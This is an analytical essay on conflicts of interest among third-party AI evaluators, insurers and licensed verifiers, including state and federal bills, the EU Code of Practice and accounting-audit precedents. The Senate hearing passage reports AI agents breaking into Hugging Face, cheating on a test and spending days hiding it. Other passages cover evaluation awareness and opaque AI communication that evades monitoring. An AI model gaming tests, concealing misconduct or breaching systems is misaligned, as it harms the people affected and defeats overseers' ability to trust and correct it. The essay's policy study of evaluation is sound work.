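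The profile calls AIUC's audits "independent". They may well be independent of ElevenLabs, but AIUC also writes the standard and earns money from the insurance policy. Hiring an outside laboratory to run the tests would only partly separate these roles, because the laboratory would still apply AIUC's standard and want more work from AIUC.

Established insurers have helped to create AIUC's market by trying to limit their own coverage of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Companies whose ordinary policies no longer cover their chatbots have a good reason to turn to AIUC.

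AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani used to be METR's chief operating officer. This creates no obvious conflict today, because METR assesses a few large developers while AIUC certifies products that businesses sell to other businesses. His past role would matter more if AIUC insured a developer that METR assesses, since a reassuring METR report would make AIUC's policy look less risky.

### How paying claims could make a tester stricter

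An insurer that passes a bad product has to pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary evaluator loses only some reputation, and only if anyone finds out. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped firefighters get better equipment. All three work at AIUC, so they are describing the virtues of their own business, but insurers do have a financial reason to prevent damage.

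How well it works depends on who pays the claims. In an invented example, a customer pays $50,000 for an audit and $100,000 for a year's insurance with a $5m limit. A sound agent has a 1% chance of causing a claim for the full limit, and a badly built one has a 4% chance. The firm might keep all the risk, or pass 90% of the premium and losses to other insurers and earn a 20% commission on the premium it passes on.

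| Who bears the losses | Expected gain from certifying a sound agent | Expected gain from certifying a bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| The certifying firm, in full | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| The certifying firm 10%, other insurers 90% | $73,000 | $58,000 |

In the first case, the firm should turn the bad agent away. In the second, it makes money either way, and its main reason to refuse is that the other insurers may eventually notice. They could then raise their price or withdraw, but they rely largely on the firm's own audit for information about each agent.

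Three $5m claims would have used up everything AIUC raised at launch, so other insurers presumably carry much of its risk. The share of each loss that AIUC bears is therefore the most useful number it could give anyone relying on its certificates.

An insurer also has little financial reason to test for harm that its policy doesn't cover. If an AI agent could cause $500m of damage and the policy pays at most $5m, the insurer bears only 1% of that loss. A firm that writes both the standard and the policy can match the standard to the policy, so that the audit is thorough on insured losses and brief on everything else. That is fair to a customer who knows the policy's exclusions, but certificates don't usually list them.

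Timing also weakens the incentive, because fees and premiums arrive this year while claims may not arrive for several years. A start-up has to show its investors growth before then.

An insurance claim suggests that the firm's own audit missed something. The firm would save money and embarrassment by finding that the customer had departed from the standard, which the firm itself wrote. A separate tester would not have this self-review conflict.

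There is a reasonable case for keeping these roles in one organization. An insurer learns from claims which requirements prevent losses and can improve the standard accordingly, whereas a separate standards body would have to ask for the data. Tech Policy Press describes a precedent from Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association that inspected and insured boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV, one of the country's safety inspection bodies.

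AIUC's model therefore weakens the incentive to go easy on customers to win repeat business, to the extent that AIUC pays its own claims. The conflict over remediation remains, because an auditor could still earn money by advising customers on how to pass. The model also makes the self-review problem worse.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

AIUC can issue certificates without anyone's approval. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance, has long proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would be accountable to the government for the results. Such regulators are now usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

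Supporters of IVOs argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to improve their methods. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has compared the arrangement to bank supervision.

In Ball's version, developers choose whether to take part. The LessWrong post *Liability for misuse of models* explains that a developer that met a licensed body's standard would get protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when customers misused its models. The non-profit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation. At an event summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, Fathom proposed a rebuttable presumption for certified developers, meaning that a court would assume the developer had taken proper care unless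 the injured person showed otherwise.

Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman and Hadfield made the public case together in August 2026, in an article titled *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. But a developer that chooses and pays its own grader keeps more control than the title suggests, and legal protection makes the problem worse. If a certificate could save a developer $100m in damages, it would gladly pay several times the normal fee to a verifier it expected to be lenient. A certificate with no legal value would create much less temptation, but fewer developers would bother to get one.

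### What the states have enacted

In March 2025, California's SB 813 offered civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that lawmakers later dropped the presumption too. The governor signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026.

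Connecticut passed a pilot programme the same year. The US Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

| | California, SB 813 | Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; the state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | Law; pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 | Introduced 23 July 2026; still in committee in September |
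| Who approves verifiers | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | A federal under secretary |
| Who must use one | Nobody | Nobody | "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5bn |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer may pay, at market rates and with no contingent fee | The developer applies to a verifier; the act doesn't say who pays | The developer retains the verifier |
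| Value in court | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Usable as evidence in some private lawsuits | Verification is mainly a legal duty |

No state had approved any verifiers by December 2026, and neither state law sets a date by which the first verifier must start work. Virginia has only ordered a study. Its General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required a state commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a licensing scheme was feasible.

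#### California

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a verifier "accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates" but forbids any payment that depends on the result. Apollo already follows almost the same policy, and the law has a similar gap because it doesn't expressly stop a verifier from selling its client a monitor or a filter. The agency must consider whether applicants identify and manage conflicts of interest, so it could ban such sales when it writes the detailed criteria.

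The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending verifiers, including for conflicts that impair independence. Each verifier must report every year any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details from its reports, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

In a lawsuit, the relevant fact is "that an audit has been performed" under a recognised standard. This wording leaves out the result, so a developer could presumably tell a court that it had commissioned an audit even if the audit went badly. The injured person's lawyers would then want to read the audit.

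#### Connecticut

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each would-be verifier names the harms it will cover, proposes an acceptable level of risk, and chooses the measurements and targets. The department then approves up to five applicants. A developer could compare their definitions of acceptable risk and pick the verifier whose definition is easiest to meet. The department can refuse a lax definition at the start, and participation has to be open, so people might notice if a developer moved from a strict verifier to a lenient one.

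A certificate can help a developer only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for a harm the verifier's approved programme covers. It has no effect when the attorney general or a state agency takes enforcement action. A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

The rule about corrections gives a verifier unusual power. A Connecticut verifier that also sold repairs could order a developer to fix a problem, offer to fix it for a fee, and leave the developer without its evidence in court if the developer did nothing. Gray Swan's clients can ignore a repair plan without that risk. Applicants must submit their own policies for avoiding conflicts of interest, and the department would be wise to reject any that allow the sale of repairs to verified companies.

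In Connecticut, the commissioner may revoke a verifier's approval if a model it passed causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent, and the harm exposes a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. Like an insurer, the verifier therefore stands to lose if the model causes harm, but it would lose future business rather than pay the victims.

The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. By then a few developers may have certificates, but courts will have had little time to decide a case involving one. The department can therefore count participants and describe methods, but it probably can't show whether certified models cause less harm.

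#### The federal bill

Under an earlier federal draft, verifiers would have audited the largest developers twice a year and reported to the director of the government's AI testing centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, and very large ones to undergo continuing assessment by licensed verifiers as well, according to BillTrack50. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that verifiers would face conflict-of-interest rules and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would monitor whether there were enough verifiers.

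A law requiring verification would guarantee verifiers some work, because developers could no longer abandon verification after a bad report, though they could still switch to another verifier. A shortage of verifiers would make switching harder, which would help verifiers stay independent, but it would also make developers wait for the required assessments.

### Insurers in place of referees

The developer's power to choose is the main target of the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay accepts that private bodies may understand frontier AI better than a government agency does, but it objects to the client-pays model. (It counts SB 813 as a failure. The liability shield did fail, but the rest of the bill became law.)

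The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would still assess the developer's safety, but with its own capital at risk. A developer that reduced its risk could expect a lower premium.

An insurer may value safety more than its customers do. Another essay from the Institute for Law and AI illustrates this with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but owners spend too little on prevention because they don't benefit from that protection, while an insurer that covers the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would gain several times over from research that made all their models safer.

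#### Too few losses to learn from

Insurers set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few large ones. In one of the clearer disputes, Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, is suing for $110m. It says false Google search results cost it $24m in sales in 2024. Insurers can't use a handful of cases like this to estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a power station.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points to a more basic problem, that insurers can't observe what they are insuring. They don't know which models a customer runs, how it governs them, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to make customers reduce it.

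This objection is serious, but it is also partly a reason to use evaluators, since an insurer that can't see inside OpenAI could hire METR or Apollo to look. The insurer would want to know about any flaw that could cost it money. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, and to insist on explicit AI cover when they buy from frontier companies. Both steps would give insurers more reason to pay for evaluations.

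#### Losses too large to insure

An insurer can lose only the money it has. If a model caused $100bn of damage and its insurer had $2bn, the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the other $98bn. The incentive is therefore weakest for the disasters that worry AI safety researchers most.

Trout (2024) proposed that the government cover such disasters directly. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join an AI Disaster Insurance Program and pay fees based on their risk. Trout preferred this to having the state back up private insurers, because the government could then influence developers without an intermediary. The government would still need assessors to measure the risk, but their pay wouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill. Trout conceded that the government's financial motive disappears for existential risks, since governments couldn't pay for those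 either. Trout has since joined AIUC, and a scheme like this would leave a private insurer with the smaller losses.

Catastrophe bonds could also raise more money than one insurer has. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a scheme in which investors put money into a separate legal entity and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose their money, which goes towards the losses. Because the money is set aside from the start, payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. But the protection depends on how the contract defines a catastrophe, and a developer could reduce the risk of triggering the bond without reducing the risk to the public.

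#### Competing on price

Developers would still choose their insurer. If one insurer demanded six months of tests and another only a questionnaire, the second could offer a cheaper and quicker policy. An insurer that is too lenient should eventually lose money, but because disasters are rare, that may take a long time.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1bn loss, so that a fair premium is $10m a year. An insurer that charges $5m has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. By then it would have collected $50m and taken customers from its stricter rivals, and the managers who set the price may have retired.

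A single insurer for the whole industry wouldn't face this competition, and it would have the most to gain from shared safety research. But it could overcharge everyone, and one bad judgement would affect every developer. A regulator could instead let insurers compete and set minimum standards for their tests and capital, but it would then need much of the expertise that private governance was supposed to make unnecessary.

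Compulsory insurance helps most with self-review, because an insurer that recommends a filter and then covers the developer has to pay if the filter fails. It also reduces the reward for leniency, though less for rare disasters than for common accidents. It helps least with remediation, because the developer pays for the safeguards and the insurer might therefore demand every one available, particularly if it also sells some.

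### Letting developers pay together

Rival developers could also monitor one another. An article on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) discusses making AI companies share liability for each other's catastrophes. They might then insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many of the largest American law firms do. If Google had to pay part of OpenAI's damages, it would have a strong reason to want OpenAI inspected thoroughly. But the members might agree to keep embarrassing findings among themselves.

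The AI Assessment Fund, proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, would share only the cost of assessments. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. These companies were each spending $19bn to $100bn a year at the time, so each contribution would have been roughly $10m to $50m, about what a large American company pays to have its accounts audited.

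The fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. It would set entry requirements, such as experience in red-teaming and good security, and move assessors to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and a company that retaliated would face sanctions.

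Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough engagement costs $1m or more, so a $50m contribution could pay for up to 50. The fund could therefore have two assessors check the same claim. It could also assign assessors at random, which was part of a reform that made pollution audits in Gujarat, India, more truthful.

Of these designs, the fund goes furthest towards ending financial dependence on one developer. An assessor that criticised Anthropic could still get its next contract from the fund. But the fund itself would face some of the pressure, because a developer that disliked the fund's assessors could stop paying unless a law required it to contribute. Developers would also still control access to their models. The plan suggests that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, so the fund's independence would depend a good deal on who wrote its rules.

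The plan doesn't ban assessors from selling remediation. Gray Swan would probably meet the red-teaming requirement, and it could offer its filter to each developer the fund sent it to. Rotation would help with self-review, since a new assessor would eventually judge the previous one's repairs. But a fund could prevent both conflicts more simply by refusing to hire firms that sell to the developers they assess.

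### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, focuses on what an audit should contain and who should be allowed to perform it. Brundage and four of his co-authors work at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes the approach. Other authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce, Fathom and AIUC, though not all of them endorse every claim.

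The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction but isn't yet feasible.
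- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The labels would help insurers and customers, who can't easily tell a two-week test from a two-month investigation. Each audit would also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and its conclusions and label would lapse automatically if those conditions changed, for example if the developer updated the model.

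But the levels measure only how far the auditor had to trust the company, so they don't show whether the auditor is independent. A firm that sells monitors to OpenAI could have all the access it needed to carry out an AAL-2 audit of OpenAI, and only separate rules on independence can deal with that conflict of interest.

The paper proposes several safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, would have to observe cooling-off periods. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop for a friendly auditor. The developer could correct factual errors before publication but could not influence the conclusions, and its board would receive the full report even if the public got a redacted one.

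Brundage and colleagues propose a new non-profit to supervise the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The non-profit's standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An auditor tempted to be lenient would then risk being caught by an expert inspector with access to its working papers, in addition to the small chance that the public would find out.

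These rules would limit all three conflicts but not eliminate any of them. Disclosure would show readers that an auditor also sells the developer a filter, but wouldn't stop the sale. An inspector could catch an auditor that had approved its own faulty repair, but only if the inspector chose to examine that audit. The developer could keep paying its auditor, because the paper doesn't settle on an alternative. The pooled fund would fill that gap fairly well, since it could pay the auditors while the supervisory body checked their work.

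## Advising governments on the rules that create demand for evaluations

The FRONTIER Act would guarantee verifiers some customers, and Illinois has already passed a law that will do much the same for auditors. From January 2028, the Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, where Brundage works, endorsed the bill. Lawmakers who write such rules need technical advice, and many of the people who can give it work for organisations that could carry out the evaluations.

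Governments pay for some of this advice. Under a technical-assistance contract, an evaluator does specified work for a regulator, such as designing a test. A grant usually leaves the evaluator freer to choose its research. In a secondment, the evaluator lends an employee to a government office for some months, and the employee may return knowing a lot about the government's plans.

Evaluators also advise for free, by answering public consultations, briefing politicians and testifying. Apollo Research responded to a US government consultation on the 2023 executive order on AI. Its *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) lists the parts of the annual US defence bill that Apollo thought would most improve AI security, and relates them to Apollo's own work. The Next Web reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR was due to brief senators on 16 September 2026, in a private session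 with Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark.

A paid adviser's interest is fairly easy to see because the contract leaves a record. When an evaluator advises a government for free, any money comes later, from developers who have to buy evaluations once a rule takes effect. Apollo can earn fees this way, but METR can't because it doesn't charge developers.

### The European AI Office's contracts

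The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate their models, ask for safety measures and restrict a model's availability. The Commission sought contractors to help with this in a call for bids, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the call's total value at €9,080,000 across six lots.

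The winners of the first lot are the easiest to identify, because FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names the members of the three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming on manipulation as a subcontractor. The consultancy Technopolis Group has announced that it will work on sociotechnical risks with several collaborators.

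| Lot | Subject | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN threats | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of control | Unclear, though METR has a contract on this subject |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; leader unclear |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group and collaborators |
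| 6 | Software and methods for testing AI agents | Unclear |

Contractors on the first five lots advise the AI Office as well as running tests. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a disaster might happen and which thresholds should cause concern. They build new tests that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. On request, they carry out red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. They also brief the Commission regularly on new models and risks.

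METR's contract covers the AI Office's approach and technical methods for assessing loss of control. Lot 3 covers the same subject, but METR doesn't say whether its contract came from this tender. The AI Office budgeted €1.8m for lot 3. If METR had won all of it, spread over three years, it would receive about €600,000 a year, or roughly 5% of the $15m it thought it could use in 2026. The contract probably matters to METR less for the money than as a way to influence how Europe measures the risk it cares about most.

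Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act. If Technopolis's new tests showed that the Code handled sociotechnical risks badly, it would be criticising a document it had helped prepare. It has worked for the regulator both times, so it doesn't have a conflict of interest between a regulator and a developer.

### What the Code requires of developers

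Developers can choose whether to sign the Code. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Developers that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. The Decoder reported that the first draft already included independent pre-release testing by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators".

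The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to have independent external evaluators, in addition to their own staff, test a model for systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation always count as systemic risks. The AI Office's tender has a lot (a separately awarded part of the contract) for each of these four.

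#### Qualifications

An external evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, suitable information security and, if it will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them. These requirements concern competence and confidentiality, so any test of financial ties has to rest on the meaning of the word "independent".

The Code also gives examples of suitable expertise for an evaluation team: a PhD or equivalent research experience, three years' work in a relevant field, and having designed a published test for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used. An evaluator whose test the AI Office adopts will more easily meet the last of these, although newcomers can still qualify through the other two.

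#### Exemptions

A developer may skip external evaluation for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must do no better on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless gains. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This exemption should cover minor updates, but rarely a new flagship model.

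The other exemption applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must also treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could write a narrow call and hope nobody suitable applied, but it would still have to justify its decision to the AI Office.

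#### Access

Evaluators should get enough access for the risk and the evaluation method. This may include the model's chains of thought, its internal activations, relevant training data and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough computing power and time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

After releasing a model, developers must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's sample contract from 2025 is much more restrictive, since testers need the company's approval to publish most results.

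These rights would be valuable to METR, whose work depends on developers' permission. But the developer still chooses the evaluators, and the Code doesn't specify how many are adequate, so the developer could replace a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one without obviously retaliating.

### How advice becomes business

SecureBio is the clearest example of one organisation holding several roles. It will help the AI Office decide which biological risks matter and build tests for them. It also assesses models for developers and asks some of them to cover its costs, so a stricter threshold could bring it more work.

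Another problem arises when an evaluator has to review its own work. Suppose SecureBio tests a model for its developer and finds little danger, and the AI Office later asks it to examine the same model. A worrying second result would cast doubt on the first. SecureBio would also know the regulator's private questions while working with companies that would like to know them. It already has a rule against sharing secret questions, which helps, but the AI Office has to trust it to keep the two jobs separate.

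The rules could be worth far more to evaluators than the advisory contracts. Suppose five developers each release two models a year, and each model needs a separate outside evaluation for each of the four risks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a lighter engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, so developers would spend $12m to $24m a year on the 40 engagements. The whole tender comes to about €3m a year if every lot lasts three years. Developers would have bought some of these evaluations anyway, and one team might cover several risks more cheaply. Still, an evaluator that expected a decent share of the work could afford to advise governments for free.

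Small details in the rules can also be worth money to evaluators. OpenAI gave Apollo three days with GPT-6 Astra, so an engagement of 20 business days would be almost seven times as long. Apollo could charge for the extra time, but it would also have a much better chance of reaching a useful conclusion.

Evaluators can influence the standard without speaking to an official. The Code requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which its glossary defines as the forefront of research, going "beyond best practice". Anyone who publishes a better method can therefore change what developers have to do. In May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) argued that models that recognise tests may behave well only during them, and that state-of-the-art assurance therefore requires giving external evaluators deeper access, including to a model's internals. The argument is technically sound, but evaluations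 with that access are also a more expensive service of the kind Apollo offers.

### Britain's in-house testers

The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself, so it depends less on evaluators' advice than a regulator without its own laboratory would. It also helps fund METR and buys outside work. Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, lists one such contract as *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. The institute bought the work through an existing purchasing system, and price counted for only 20% of the score. That weighting makes sense because a cheap but poor test could give false reassurance.

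A government with skilled staff can check whether a contractor's test measures what it should, run a rival test if the result looks convenient, and tell when a contractor recommends more testing than a risk warrants. But the institute, often called UK AISI, also has some interest in demand for testing. It has described a more sophisticated approach in which testing would continue throughout a model's life, for example when training produces record scores or when the developer adds a major feature. More testing of this kind would justify a larger institute as well as more contracts, though the government would not make a commercial profit.

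Public employees can also come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI safety centre, an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants American models to succeed may dislike a bad evaluation result as much as a developer does.

### Apollo and METR before the Senate

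On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, steps to keep models' reasoning readable, and stronger monitoring in training, testing and use (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Apollo sells evaluations and a monitor, so two of the recommendations could bring it business.

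Hobbhahn was frank at the hearing about the limits of monitoring. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people couldn't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He said that training other models to translate would be "a very brittle solution" and that researchers had no reliable one. Even so, an unsolved problem is a reason to pay for more research and testing, and Hobbhahn published his account of the day, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), on a page whose banner repeats "Try Watcher".

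Liu reports testimony from five witnesses at the hearing, including three with ties to evaluators: Hobbhahn, METR's president Chris Painter, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who sits on Apollo's board. Liu's article introduces Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher and head of the AI Futures Project but doesn't mention the board seat. Kokotajlo's views on AI risk predate Apollo, but senators should know when two witnesses have ties to the same company.

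The hearing also showed why politicians want to hear from evaluators. Without METR's testimony, senators would have known much less about the kind of incident they were supposed to prevent. Sam Altman declined the subcommittee's invitation, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley, but Painter explained that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a security test, that roughly 1,200 had joined a shared message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the break-in. The agents had been trying to cheat on the test, and then spent days trying to hide it.

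### Do evaluators write their own demand?

Apollo Research is open about wanting outside assessment to become routine. It argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside evaluator can develop those skills once and use them at several developers. In its view, this works only if such assessments become the norm "rather than a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative developer". The economic argument is reasonable, but it also means that Apollo's business depends on a norm it is asking governments to help create.

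The best defence of evaluators who advise governments on these rules is that expertise is scarce. The Frontier Model Forum calls the third-party field "relatively nascent" and says outsiders can be especially helpful in specialised or classified areas where developers may lack the expertise. According to Find a Tender, a contract worth about £64,000 to review the British institute's risk-assessment methods went to a supplier without competition "for technical reasons". If even that institute sometimes finds only one suitable supplier, excluding everyone with an interest in the rules would leave governments with few advisers, and some of those left would work for the developers.

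But the pool of expertise may be larger than it looks. A Fortune commentary (2026) argued that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, security firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that there is no system that "requires and rewards" independent evaluation. Organisations that don't sell evaluations also want more of them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends meaningful access for outside evaluators because they currently lack the time and access for rigorous tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes calls from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates for independent assessment.

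The evaluators didn't invent the general case for outside testing, and their support for it isn't a good reason to reject it. Their influence matters more in the details, such as how many days a test should take, which risks need a separate evaluation and what counts as adequate experience. These details determine how much an evaluator can earn, and few outsiders can check them. News From The States (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reports that lawmakers who want compulsory audits are still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls.

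### What protects the regulator

The AI Act has at least one safeguard. Article 68 requires experts on the scientific panel that the Commission draws on to be independent of any provider of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission (2025) planned to appoint 60 experts to the panel in a personal capacity. Article 92 applies the same criteria to independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf. It is less clear how the criteria apply to an organisation that takes no investment from developers but accepts money for its costs.

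The Code also gives the AI Office some ways to check an evaluation. Developers must describe the access their evaluators had, or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. They must also provide any available external reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A regulator with competent staff could use these to spot an evaluator that was too easily satisfied.

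Disclosure is patchier. METR discloses its contract with the AI Office and its funding from the British institute, but not the contract's value. FAR.AI names its partners and subcontractors but doesn't say whether any of them also work for developers. The public tender notice covers the tasks and legal basis, while rules on conflicts of interest would normally be in the detailed specifications and the contracts.

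Neither METR's description of its contract nor FAR.AI's announcement mentions a rule against evaluating a company while advising on its supervision. The contracts evidently allow some overlap, since METR advises the AI Office on loss of control and examines the same risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. The overlap would be more worrying for an evaluator with fees at stake.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to developers selecting their own evaluators and proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding. If such a body paid for evaluations, evaluators who advise governments would have less reason to please developers, but they could still gain from rules that required more testing.

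A narrower rule would be easier to introduce. The AI Office could let an evaluator help design a test for a risk but not set the threshold at which developers must buy further tests. It could also require the evaluator to list all its income from developers and to stay out of any official examination of a model it had already assessed for the developer. SecureBio could then keep advising on biology, and the AI Office would need a second biology team only for models that SecureBio had already tested.

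## What audits in accounting, credit rating and pollution control show

AI evaluators have completed too few evaluations to show whether payment changes their findings, but researchers have studied the question for decades in other trades where the client pays. The evidence that this arrangement distorts findings is strong for pollution audits and fairly good for credit ratings. Researchers still disagree about accounting, where the main worry has been auditors who also sell consulting.

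### Enron and the ban on side business

A financial auditor checks whether a company's managers have reported its finances according to accounting rules. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion, but the company pays for it and often buys tax advice, consulting or software from the auditor's firm.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen earned about as much from Enron for other services as for the audit. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* (Habib, 2012) quotes two accounting researchers who put the fees for other services at $26m but saw "no evidence whatsoever" that these had caused Andersen's problems. They have a point, because even without selling other services, Andersen would have risked losing roughly $26m in audit fees by upsetting Enron.

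Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling nine types of service to the companies they audit. These include bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and running the client's internal audit. Most of these services would create a self-review conflict. For example, an auditor that designed a client's accounting system would later have to judge whether the system's figures were reliable.

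The Act also has a cooling-off rule. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. The firm temporarily loses the client, so it has a reason to care where its staff go next. If the METR employee who turned down a job at Anthropic had accepted one that was senior enough, a similar rule would have kept METR from assessing Anthropic for about a year. A research job wouldn't have counted, and the rule doesn't cover people who move from the company to the auditor. Such a rule would also be disruptive in AI, because Anthropic would find it much harder to replace METR than a company would to replace one large accounting firm with another.

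### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

Researchers could hardly study auditors' conflicts of interest in America until 2001, when companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors. The regulator had believed that about a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditors. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the first disclosures showed that more than 95% did, and that these services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor. AI evaluators' contracts are about as hard to see today as auditors' were then, so outsiders could be just as wrong about who sells what to whom.

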